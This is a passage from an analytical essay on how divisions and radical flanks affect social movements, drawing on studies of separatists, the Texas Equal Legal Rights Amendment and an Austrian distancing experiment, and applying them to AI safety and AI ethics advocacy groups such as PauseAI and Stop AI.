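The study also links variety to competition. Goals grew more varied until there were about 127 organisations, and tactics until there were about 108. Beyond those points, variety fell as the number of organisations rose further. Olzak and Ryo think that new organisations bring in new ideas at first, but that in a crowded field they compete for the same resources, so fewer start and more die. The sociologist Doug McAdam had described something similar in the civil rights movement after 1965, when its growing number of organisations came into conflict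 and found new tactics more slowly.

Yet the Commission's budget kept rising with the number of organisations, even after Olzak and Ryo accounted for variety. Any harm from competition by then didn't show up in this measure. Their data also didn't record whether the organisations got on with each other, so the index would be the same whether two groups with different goals were close allies or refused to speak.

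### Why governments concede to divided separatists

*Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (Cunningham 2011) tested this question across many countries, using new data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and the concessions that states made to them. A state might exploit a movement's divisions to defeat it or make concessions to some of its factions, and Cunningham found that concessions were much more common. Divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than united ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive one.

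Yet concessions to united movements seemed to settle disputes more effectively. Cunningham concludes that states use concessions to bargain as well as to end conflicts. A state can offer a mild concession to a moderate faction, as the authority could in Gupta's game, and see who accepts it.

Counting concessions alone makes division look better than it is. Suppose a region has three separatist parties. The government allows schools to teach in the local language, which satisfies the first party, and later gives the region a larger budget, which satisfies the second. The third still wants independence and keeps campaigning for it. In a neighbouring country, a single party negotiates for years and then signs one agreement on self-rule, which ends the dispute. The divided movement has received twice as many concessions, but most people would rather have the agreement.

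Division may also make war more likely. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), Cunningham found that more divided self-determination movements were much more likely to experience civil war. The theory is that division makes bargaining harder because the government doesn't know what the movement as a whole would accept, and no faction can promise that the others will keep to a deal.

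Krause, in *The Structure of Success*, thinks that how power is distributed among a movement's factions matters, not how many factions there are. He calls a group significant if it is the strongest in its movement or at least a third as large as the strongest, measured by members, money or seats in shared institutions. He sees no serious internal competition in a movement with one giant group and twenty tiny ones, because only the giant is significant, but he does see it in a movement with two equal groups, even if they have signed an alliance.

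Krause tested this on 17 campaigns in the Palestinian and Algerian national movements. He scored each campaign on a scale from failure to total success. Total success meant a new state, while recognition by the United Nations and control of territory fell in between. Campaigns with one dominant group did best. A group with no serious rival can expect to govern the new state, so it has a strong reason to pursue one. Where several groups are close in strength, the weaker ones have more to gain by competing with each other for recruits and money than by pursuing a state, and they sometimes do so through violence that ruins a negotiation.

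Krause and Cunningham could both be right, since a state can make frequent small concessions to a movement that never gets its own country. But two national movements are a narrow basis for a general rule, and frequent small concessions may be worth more to a reform movement than to a national one. A group campaigning for a cleaner river that wins half of what it wants has still improved the river, and its rivals are unlikely to start a war over the rest.

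### Do splits cause failure, or follow it?

All of these findings are about things that occur together, and in each case the cause could run the other way.

| Research | Kind of division | Finding | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamson and the reanalyses | Schism | Groups that split succeeded less often | Failing groups split |
| Benford | Open dispute over how to describe the problem | Groups at the extremes fell apart | Groups that were already losing support argued more about why |
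| Soule and King | Competition | Competition led to specialisation, which lowered survival | Weak groups specialised because they could afford nothing else |
| Olzak and Ryo | Variety | More protest and a larger budget | A growing movement attracted new kinds of organisation |
| Cunningham | Number of factions, which mixes variety and competition | More frequent concessions | Concessions divided the movement |
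| Krause | Competition between groups of similar strength | Less progress towards a state | People joined whichever group was already winning |

If defeat causes organisations to split, comparing win rates can make splits look harmful even when they had no effect on the outcome. Suppose 50 of 100 organisations win and 50 lose, for reasons unrelated to unity. Ten of the winners later split, as do 30 of the losers, whose members blame each other for the defeat. A researcher who compares them afterwards will find that 10 of the 40 organisations that split had won (25 per cent), compared with 40 of the 60 that stayed together (67 per cent), even though the splits caused none of the difference.

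Real organisations do break up under the pressure of defeat. As political opportunities closed for Students for a Democratic Society, a leading organisation in the movement against the Vietnam War, one wing became more willing to use violence and another argued that violence would only drive away the public. In Britain, Kretschmer notes, anti-nuclear activists had disagreed about policy and strategy from the beginning, but their disagreements became much more visible once the movement was in decline. Someone who began following the movement at that point might have concluded that the disagreements were causing the decline.

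Success can also divide a movement. When activists win the one thing they all wanted, some leave, and those who remain may find they have little else in common. Campaigns against slavery and for women's rights both lost momentum after major victories. A concession could similarly split separatists if some want to accept it and others want to hold out. That would produce Cunningham's result even if division hadn't caused the concession.

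Growth causes splits too. Kretschmer finds that they are common when a movement is popular and money is plentiful, because people who leave an organisation can easily start another. Outsiders tend to overlook these splits if both organisations survive, so case studies of famous break-ups probably include too many fatal ones. Observers may also mistake splitting for weakness. Gerlach (1971) argued that people do this because they wrongly assume a movement needs a central chain of command to be efficient.

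The same doubt applies to the favourable evidence. Olzak and Ryo found that variety increased protest, but also that protest increased variety. By their estimates, 100 extra protests in one year went with a rise of about 0.01 in the index for goals the next year, and more money from foundations and companies also went with more varied goals. They guarded against the simplest mistake by comparing each outcome with the previous year's variety. But if the whole movement was growing for several years, last year's variety would predict this year's protests even if it had no effect on them. They allowed for a steady trend over time, but this would remove only part of the problem because the movement rose and fell instead of growing steadily.

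Haines's funding results come from the same years of growth and have a similar problem. Cases where people deliberately used a quarrel are easier to interpret. For instance, moderates in the Texas women's movement presented the radicals as their enemies to win over legislators, so the order of events is at least clear.

Better evidence would include the dates of both the split and the decline. If schisms cause failure, an organisation should start losing members, money or votes in the legislature after it splits, not in the two or three years before. It would also help to follow the people who leave, because members who quit politics are a loss to the movement, while those who join a new group may not be. A study that follows only the original organisation would count both the same way.

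## What moderates gain and lose by disowning radicals

A moderate group usually can't stop radicals from acting, but it can condemn them, defend them or say nothing, and its choice may change how the public, politicians and its own members see it. A history of the women's movement in Texas and an experiment in Austria both found that moderates gained by publicly separating themselves from radicals. Neither shows whether this harmed the radicals or whether the moderates lost any of their own members as a result.

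### What counts as distancing

Distancing is a moderate group's public rejection of a radical group's tactics or aims. In the invented river town, the trust would distance itself by telling the local paper that pouring concrete into the outfall pipe was wrong. It could reject that tactic and still agree that the dye works should stop polluting the river.

A group that stays silent leaves people to work out for themselves how it is related to the radicals. The moderates in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues stayed silent and still gained a little support. A group can also distance itself from radicals in public while coordinating with them in private, which would work until somebody found out. For example, the trust's director could condemn the concrete, then phone the people who poured it to agree on dates for the next protest.

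Much of the criticism inside movements involves no distancing from radicals. Ghaziani and Kretschmer mention two cases in which the more radical man criticised the more moderate one. Malcolm X attacked Martin Luther King for wanting to be part of the white man's world, and W. E. B. Du Bois had earlier criticised the more cautious Booker T. Washington. Moderate groups also attack rivals that are no more radical than they are, often over money or credit. Such an attack gives the public no reason to see the attacker as the milder of the two.

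### The Texas Equal Legal Rights Amendment

Texas had many laws that treated women and men differently, and from 1957 campaigners tried to end this by amending the state constitution. The University of Texas School of Law's *Texas Equal Rights Amendment* credits the effort to the Texas Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs and its past president, the Dallas lawyer Hermine Tobolowsky. The Texas Women's Foundation's *Hermine Tobolowsky Mother of the Texas ERA* recounts that some legislators were "amused" by her first testimony. The legislature did not pass the amendment until 1971.

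The sociologists Holly McCammon, Erin Bergner and Sandra Arch argue in *Are You One of Those Women?* that conflict among women in the movement helped them win. One group distanced itself from another to gain politicians' support, which contributed to a radical flank effect and opened a legislature that had been largely closed to the movement. The moderates' separation from the radicals was therefore a deliberate tactic, not just an impression that legislators formed.

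The moderates also made their request sound small. In a 1994 speech, published in Veteran Feminists of America's *Hermione Dalkowitz Tobolowsky*, Tobolowsky said they added "Legal" to the amendment's name because "we were doing nothing but changing laws". But the amendment was sweeping, guaranteeing equality under the law regardless of sex, race, creed or colour.

Tobolowsky explained the legislators' motives differently than the sociologists did. In the speech, she remembered many opponents voting yes in 1971 because women angry about earlier votes kept removing their colleagues from office. She said the opponents also felt sure that the public would reject the amendment, which could not take effect without a statewide vote. Voters approved it four to one in November 1972.

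As a campaign leader, Tobolowsky had some reason to credit voters whom her own side had organised, but her explanation doesn't depend on radicals. The two explanations could both be true if colleagues' defeats made legislators want to settle and the moderates' distance from other feminists made them acceptable people to settle with. The timing doesn't separate the explanations, because the women's liberation movement was growing nationally in the same years that opponents were losing their seats. The votes of individual legislators would be better evidence, because if Tobolowsky was right, the members who switched sides should have come mainly from districts where a colleague had just lost.

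The moderates also had an unusually easy audience. The Texas Observer (1974) reported that the vote had raised "about as much interest as a sewer bond referendum", and organised opposition appeared only two years later, warning of unisex toilets and shared prison cells. In 1972 hardly anyone was trying to persuade Texans that the professional women and the radicals were the same people. The case is therefore better evidence that distancing can win over legislators than that it can work against a hostile campaign.

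### An experiment in Austria

The preprint *They're going too far* tested distancing on 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists. The researchers translated Simpson and colleagues' descriptions of two climate groups and renamed the groups. KlimaJetzt ("ClimateNow") used either moderate or radical tactics. KlimaAlarm ("ClimateAlert"), which was always moderate, either endorsed what KlimaJetzt did or distanced itself from it. Each participant read one of the four combinations and rated KlimaAlarm.

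| Average rating of KlimaAlarm | KlimaJetzt moderate, endorsed | KlimaJetzt moderate, disowned | KlimaJetzt radical, endorsed | KlimaJetzt radical, disowned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3.84 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 4.60 |
| Willingness to act for it | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Warmth | 4.43 | 4.05 | 4.61 | 5.16 |
| Competence | 4.73 | 4.59 | 4.80 | 5.30 |
| Belief that other people support it | 4.25 | 4.11 | 4.81 | 5.05 |

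When KlimaAlarm disowned the other group, it had 0.48 standard deviations more support if that group was radical than if it was moderate. When KlimaAlarm endorsed the other group, the difference was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. Participants also saw KlimaAlarm as less radical, and identified with it more, when it disowned radicals. This is the sequence the contrast theory predicts, though the researchers measured these steps and did not vary them separately.

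A moderate group can't choose whether there are radicals in its movement, so if there already are, it should care most about the gap between 3.96 and 4.60. This 0.64-point gap is roughly 0.35 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.20 to 0.50. It shrinks to 0.50 points after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics.

The experiment had no version in which KlimaAlarm said nothing, so it can't show how much of the gap came from disowning radicals and how much from endorsing them. In the American results, moderates who stayed silent gained 0.14 standard deviations in support from the presence of a radical group, which is much closer to the Austrian figure for endorsing (0.07) than to the one for disowning (0.48). If silence works about the same way in both countries, most of the gap comes from disowning, and a group that endorses radicals loses little compared with one that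 keeps quiet. This is a guess, because it compares two countries and two slightly different measures of support.

When KlimaAlarm disowned another moderate group, its support barely changed and its warmth rating fell by 0.38 points, probably too much to be chance. People seem to reward a group for criticising behaviour they dislike themselves, and to think less of it for criticising a harmless group.

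### Will people hear it and believe it?

The argument for distancing holds only if people hear the moderates' statement, believe it, and don't conclude that the whole cause is suspect. The Austrian experiment put the statement in front of people, and nobody in it disputed what KlimaAlarm said.

Outside an experiment, many people will see a blockade on the news and never learn that another group condemned it. Suppose three in ten viewers do learn of it. If disowning radicals produces a gain of 0.35 standard deviations among those who hear, the average gain across all viewers is about 0.1 (0.3 × 0.35). This overstates the gain, because the 0.35 compares disowning radicals with endorsing them, and most groups would otherwise have said nothing. Lobbyists have less of a problem because they can tell a legislator in person, which may be why distancing looks so useful in the Texas case.

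People are more likely to believe a group's statement disowning radicals if it matches what the group does. The trust would be more convincing if it had always worked within the law and shared no staff or money with the people who used the concrete. If it had secretly coordinated with them, its statement would be false, and a leaked message could leave it worse off than if it had said nothing. Opponents also have strong reasons to dispute even an honest statement. A British minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", a phrase far easier to remember than any explanation of how the two differed.

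The last premise is the weakest, because some people are already suspicious of the whole cause. Mayrhofer and colleagues found that reader comments on Fridays for Future in the right-leaning Welt became less favourable after Last Generation began blocking roads in January 2022. By a rough calculation, the odds of a more favourable comment fell by almost 40 per cent. Comments in the left-leaning Zeit showed no clear change. Something else could have caused the drop, but it suggests that the readers most likely to blame moderates for a blockade already disliked them, and those readers are also the least likely to believe what a moderate group says.

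Disowning radicals can improve moderates' reputation if people believe them, but it does not repair damage to the policy itself. For example, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that support for climate measures fell after radical protest.

Moderates may also overestimate how much public suspicion they face. *Reasonable or radical* (Köhler and colleagues, 2025) compared German opinion of climate activists who march with opinion of those who glue themselves to streets. In a sample of 267 activists, the marchers thought the public saw them more negatively than it did. Members of the public also underestimated how popular the marchers were with other people. A group that plans to condemn radicals to repair its reputation should first check how the public sees it.

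### What distancing can cost

One objection is that moderates who disown radicals repeat their opponents' language. A spokesperson who says "we are not eco-terrorists" accepts that some climate activists are. Labels like this spread easily. In Germany, talk of climate terrorists led to talk of a "Green Army Faction", by analogy with the left-wing militants of the Red Army Faction (Lederer et al., 2024). In Britain, the Daily Mail had already used "eco-zealots" over a thousand times when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, applied the term to Just Stop Oil in June 2023, according to Berglund and colleagues.

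Moderates can avoid most of this by describing what happened without using the label. "We don't block roads, and we want the government to stop licensing new oil fields" separates the groups and uses half the sentence to state the demand. A bad choice of words may also do little harm, since hostile reports reduced donations only slightly, if at all, in the experiment by Bechtoldt and colleagues.

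Disowning radicals might also make it easier to punish them. Judges and ministers expect criticism from a movement when they jail its members for four or five years, as happened to five Just Stop Oil activists. If the best-known environmental charities have already called the activists a menace, a harsh sentence carries less political risk. This is plausible, but it would be hard to show that a charity's statement lengthened anyone's sentence. A group can also reject a tactic while opposing the punishment, and it has a selfish reason to oppose it, because new limits on protest also apply to its own marches.

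Staying silent about radicals also carries legal risks. In the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, the authorities mostly pursued organisers who worked openly and refused to condemn the saboteurs. But some of those organisers supported the saboteurs, so they could not have honestly condemned them without changing their minds.

The objection that disowning radicals loses members is harder to answer, because committed supporters often admire the radicals or have friends among them. The Austrian participants were not activists, so we can't infer from their approval how a group's own volunteers would react. Robnett and colleagues describe moderates as the bridge between a movement's radicals and a conservative flank that has links to state officials. A moderate group that denounces the radicals may please the officials but lose its influence over the radicals. Public quarrels also spoil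 the appearance of unity, which the sociologist Charles Tilly listed with worthiness, numbers and commitment as qualities that make a movement effective.

Whether resignations hurt the movement depends on who leaves and where they go. If 200 of the river trust's 5,000 members resign over its statement and join the radicals, the movement has lost nobody, and the trust may replace them with people who had been put off by the concrete. But if those 200 ran the petition stalls and give up campaigning, a small rise in public goodwill won't make up for their loss.

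Finally, moderates may give up bargaining pressure. A group that has condemned the radicals can hardly promise an official that a concession will calm them, and may be unable to find out whether it would. Yet the radicals' threat doesn't depend on the moderates' approval. After the trust condemns the tactic, the council still fears more concrete in the pipe, and it can now make a deal with a respectable group. In Gupta's game, moderates have no other reason to separate. Albania in 1990, where moderates condemned the rioters before winning concessions, fits this pattern.

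Moderates lose more by disowning radicals when an official wants peace that only the radicals can provide. A moderate group in that position might publicly reject the radicals' tactics but keep talking to them openly, for example as a mediator. This is more honest than secret coordination, and a leaked message would harm the group less.

### When radicals use violence

Moderates have the strongest case for distancing themselves from radicals when the radicals hurt people or threaten to. Violence is the radical tactic most likely to harm moderates, according to the University of Hamburg's summary of a review by Chamberlain and Madsen. A violent flank also makes a crackdown easier to justify, so moderates have more need to look peaceful.

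The Austrian result applies more directly here than to sit-down protests, because the researchers based KlimaJetzt on the stone-throwing radicals in the American climate experiment. People might reward moderates much less for disowning activists who only sat in a road, especially if they thought the activists had a point.

Most of the objections are also weaker in this case. Fewer members will resign because their group condemned an attack on a person, and the group can often do without those who would. Moderates can call for fair trials without arguing that nobody should be punished. They also lose little useful pressure by disowning radicals, at least in a democracy, where riots have tended to lose a cause votes and armed groups have kept people away from its marches.

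Disowning radicals still has limits. Dasch and colleagues found a clear gain for moderates beside a violent flank in only one of their two experiments, so moderates can't count on gaining from the comparison. When protesters turned violent in the 1960s, newspapers wrote about the disorder, and a statement from the NAACP would not have taken the riots off the front page. Responding too quickly is also risky because governments have sometimes planted agents to start violence and discredit a peaceful movement. A moderate group that immediately names the culprits may help to blame people who had nothing to do with the violence.

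## Who is radical and who is moderate in AI advocacy

A group needs to know who the radicals in its movement are, and whether outsiders associate it with them, before it can decide whether to disown them. That is hard to know in AI advocacy because two sets of campaigners criticise the same companies for different reasons. AI safety advocates campaign mainly against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control, while AI ethics advocates campaign mainly against present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour harms and concentrated corporate power. The clearest radical flanks are probably inside each camp, although one camp can look like the other's radical flank.

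### What the two camps want

AI safety advocates fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. In May 2023, leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Advocates differ widely on the remedy. Those inside governments and AI companies have mostly worked for safety tests, transparency rules and more research. PauseAI, a network of national campaign groups, wants much more. Writing for the network in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding treaty with a permanent body to enforce it.

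AI ethics advocates start with the people AI already affects. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, lists those who mine the raw materials, supply the content, moderate the output, live near the data centres, or have the technology used on them without their consent. She objects to calling AI's spread inevitable because doing so hides that powerful people are choosing it. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-director Sarah Myers West argues that the push to put AI everywhere gives technology companies new kinds of power over society. Proposed remedies include bans on facial recognition, accountability for companies and public control over where data centres go. EPIC, an American privacy group, published a joint statement demanding that data centres run without fossil fuels.

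The ethics side mainly complains that talk of extinction is speculative, takes attention from proven harms and suits the companies, according to Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2023 the editors of Nature similarly urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North worry about future suffering while ignoring "actual suffering" elsewhere.

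Safety advocates seldom deny that the present harms are real, but they mostly complain about the allies they might attract. In Transformer, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, predicts that any alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by people with a poor grasp of the facts, for example about data centres' water use. Da Rui and Fournes dislike the inflammatory tone of anti-AI activism, which they say sometimes includes talk of violence. These complaints hardly apply to a research institute or a privacy group, so they are better evidence of a dispute with populist protesters than with AI ethics advocates in general.

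### Demands and tactics

The table shows roughly where the main kinds of group stood in 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

| Group | Main demand | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Insider safety groups | Tests, transparency and safety research | Briefings, reports, jobs in government and AI companies |
| ControlAI | Safety rules that address the risk of extinction | Lobbying, advertising, paid videos |
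| PauseAI | A pause on the most powerful general systems | Lawful protests, letters to politicians |
| Stop AI | A permanent worldwide ban on AGI and anything more capable | Blockades and other civil disobedience |
| EPIC, Center for AI & Digital Policy | Privacy, fairness and accountability | Policy work, joint statements |
| AI Now Institute | Less corporate power over how AI develops | Research, support for organising |
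| Local data-centre opponents | An end or changes to a particular project | Petitions, public meetings |
| Extinction Rebellion's AI protesters | An end to Meta's AI expansion | Chalk-spraying and entering offices |

A group's demands and tactics often differ in how radical they are. PauseAI's demand would halt the main work of some of the world's richest companies, but the group forbids its members from breaking the law. The activists who chalked "Meta Makes Kings" on an office window in New York used more radical tactics than PauseAI, though a ban on AGI would cost the industry far more than anything they wrote.

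Bill Moyer, a writer on movement strategy, argued that movements need four roles. Citizens make a concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, change agents organise the public, and rebels force an issue onto the agenda. Da Rui and Fournes apply this scheme to AI advocacy, casting ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as reformers, PauseAI as a change agent, and groups that draw on general anti-AI feeling as rebels. They consider PauseAI's protests different from rebellion because the protests are meant to show politicians how many voters care. The distinction is reasonable, but a group has an obvious reason to choose a respectable role for itself, and passers-by who see people with placards may not notice the difference.

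Other audiences would order the groups differently. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Someone who agrees with Sacks may see a safety lobbyist as an extremist, while critics on the left may think the same lobbyist is too friendly with the industry. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* traces the safety movement's rise partly to its major donors and its work with leading AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety advocate who used to work at OpenAI, told the Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy" with those companies.

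Insiders also disagree about whether to seek popular support. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that safety advocates who seek it will release forces they cannot control. Groups with a moderate style may also criticise other moderates. ControlAI avoids demonstrations, but it devotes more than 500 words of its published strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's main funder.

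### Is one camp the other's radical flank?

If an ethics group asks a legislature to require bias tests for hiring software in the same week that a safety group warns of human extinction, the tests may look modest by comparison, or a legislator may decide that all critics of AI are cranks. One camp can be the other's radical flank in this way only if audiences notice both, see them as one movement, and can rank them by radicalism. For the flank to help a common cause, a gain for one camp must also serve the other's aims.

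Some audiences see the protest groups as one movement. When Transformer published its guide to them, PauseAI supporters complained that it labelled them "anti-AI", and the editors added a clarification. If a specialist publication can fail to distinguish the groups, a busy legislator can too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an AI-generated picture, used in coverage of a March 2026 rally against the AI race, that showed a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner behind the crowd.

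There is also evidence that people see the causes as separate. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people's ratings of extinction risks and of immediate risks formed two clusters, which suggests that they think of these as different problems. Waging Nonviolence (2025) described protests over AI as scattered and local, with no common call for action. Critics also attack the two groups in different terms. They call safety advocates "doomers", while da Rui and Fournes report that parts of the industry portray data-centre opponents as saboteurs or foreign plants.

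The separation may be weakening. Bello (2026), in *Mobilising against two existential threats*, argues that protests against data centres challenge both climate change and the danger AI poses to humanity. Labour unions and a conservative think tank have signed a declaration of AI priorities promoted by the Future of Life Institute, a safety group. Such alliances make it easier to see a single movement and to blame all its members for what one of them does.

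Ranking the camps is harder, because a concession to one would often meet none of the other's demands. A bias test for hiring software does nothing about loss of control over a future system, and a pause on training new systems would leave biased software in use. Neither demand is a milder form of the other, so it is difficult to say which camp is moderate. A technology company might prefer the bias test because it is cheaper, while a police force would probably prefer a pause on superintelligence to a ban on facial recognition.

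Some advocates also support groups outside their own camp. Émile Torres is a prominent critic of the AI safety community and of effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplies much of that community's money. Yet Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast and posted a photograph in one of its T-shirts. This makes more sense if Torres and Stop AI share an enemy in the AI companies than if groups fall on a single scale with extinction fears at one end and ethics at the other.

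Most people probably do not notice both camps. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay urging safety advocates to talk more about present harms, reports that over 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose data-centre projects. It contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but someone who has met a data-centre campaigner could easily be unaware of PauseAI.

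Safety groups reach many more people online, though not always under their own names. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 received about 8,000 views in total, while one video it paid an established creator to make received 1.6 million. Viewers may remember the warning without remembering which group paid for it. Politicians and their staff are more likely to know both camps, because both lobby them. They therefore seem more likely than voters to contrast the two.

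Some of one camp's gains also help the other. According to the same essay, community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data-centre construction in 2025. A safety advocate who wants to slow the training of powerful systems could welcome this, provided the companies don't build elsewhere. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a more general reason for common interests: present harms from AI could make other threats to humanity worse. A society divided by disinformation, for instance, may find it harder to agree on how to control a dangerous technology.

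Other gains would help only one side. A city's ban on facial recognition does not slow the development of superintelligence, and a treaty on superintelligence would not help someone wrongly identified by facial recognition. Some gains could even do harm. Safety rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow might lower the risk of an accident but increase the corporate power that AI Now opposes. The essay expresses hope that testing, incident reporting and independent oversight would serve both causes, but concedes that this is the least proven part of its argument.

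Voters may be more willing than the advocates to combine the two agendas. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies tested included an emergency "kill switch" and more local control over data centres. This suggests that a group can campaign for a mix of policies without first persuading people to worry about catastrophe. But people who support policies in a survey may not care enough about any of them to help the groups campaigning for them.

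### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

The four conditions hold much better inside the safety camp. PauseAI and Stop AI both oppose the race to build AGI, protest outside the same companies and have names that are easy to confuse. A pause would give Stop AI part of what it wants. It is also easy to tell which group is more radical, because Stop AI goes further in both its demands and its tactics.

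Stop AI split from PauseAI over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, but its leaders would not allow illegal action, so the two men founded Stop AI in 2024. The split was small and gave each group a clearer identity. PauseAI could keep its promise to obey the law, and people who wanted to risk arrest could join Stop AI.

In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September he spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi began a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Observers often connect Reichstadter's strike with Stop AI, but the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) reports that he had left the group in August after internal disputes. A brief PauseAI protest had frustrated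 Trazzi, who wanted something harder to ignore. A group can get the credit or blame for a radical act by someone who has already left, or lose an activist because its own protests seem too tame.

Stop AI had its own dispute over how radical to be. In autumn 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought that frightening people about extinction made them shut down. Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat. In November, by the group's account, Kirchner hit Hall after being refused access to the group's money. Hall said Kirchner had told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI feared that Kirchner might attack people at AI companies and warned the authorities, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat.

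Both groups immediately condemned violence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and publicly described what had happened. PauseAI US, which has separate leaders from the international PauseAI organisation, said it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI named. Both statements can be true if the protest came before the split, but an opponent could use the shared history to question how separate the groups are.

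Opponents have already tried to tie safety advocates to violence. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A blog in the alleged attacker's name discussed a book about extinction from AI. Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, blamed incendiary language from "doomers", a word that covers everyone from Stop AI to people who write cautious policy papers. PauseAI can show that it forbids violence, but it cannot easily escape a label based on its beliefs.

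Nobody has measured whether Stop AI made PauseAI more or less popular. PauseAI held its largest protest about three months after the lockdown, so the episode did not stop it from growing. The protest might have been larger without the bad publicity, or the episode might have brought in people who were worried about AI and wanted a peaceful group to join. PauseAI was also short of money. It had raised about $600,000 since 2023 and in 2026 expected its funds to run out in October, but many things other than Stop AI could explain why donors were reluctant.

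After November 2025 Stop AI softened its message about extinction and moved closer to the ethics camp, but it kept its radical tactics. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, told Morgan that the group was speaking more about surveillance, job losses, autonomous weapons and resource use, alongside extinction. Members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group. It still supported civil disobedience, and in August 2026 Kaufmyn was due to begin 14 days in jail after a conviction connected with a protest, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

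The ethics camp may also have a radical flank. EPIC and the AI Now Institute look like groups an official could negotiate with, compared with Extinction Rebellion activists who enter Meta's offices. However, Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) describes a less clear division in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, where residents, farmers and Extinction Rebellion campaigners all objected to a Meta data centre that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. The campaign won, but local politicians would have had good reason to listen to the farmers and residents even without the radicals.

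It may therefore make more sense to treat each camp as having its own radical flank than to call one camp the flank of the other. Even then, the flanks can overlap. Stop AI, which comes from the safety movement, now campaigns on both sets of harms and could become a radical flank for ethics groups too.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Even if neither camp is the other's flank, they could still compete for attention. Hoes and Gilardi tested one form of this in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about extinction risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the same style, so that differences in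 writing would not affect the answers.

Participants rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. As expected, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the testing of many hypotheses.

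| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

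Six of the seven changes go in the wrong direction for the distraction argument. The exception is in the second experiment, where people thought immediate harms would matter less after reading about extinction, and chance would rarely produce so large a fall. The third experiment did not replicate it. A rough calculation puts the third experiment's plausible range at −0.18 to 0.40, which includes a small fall but not one of 0.42. Participants rated one immediate harm in the second experiment and all of them in the third, a difference that could affect the results.

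This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about newspapers, funders and governments. A reader can worry about two things at once, but an editor with one free page has to choose between two stories, and a committee with one afternoon has to choose its witnesses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

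*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside such talk. But this evidence has the same weakness as Haines's income figures. Interest in AI as a whole was rising, so immediate harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

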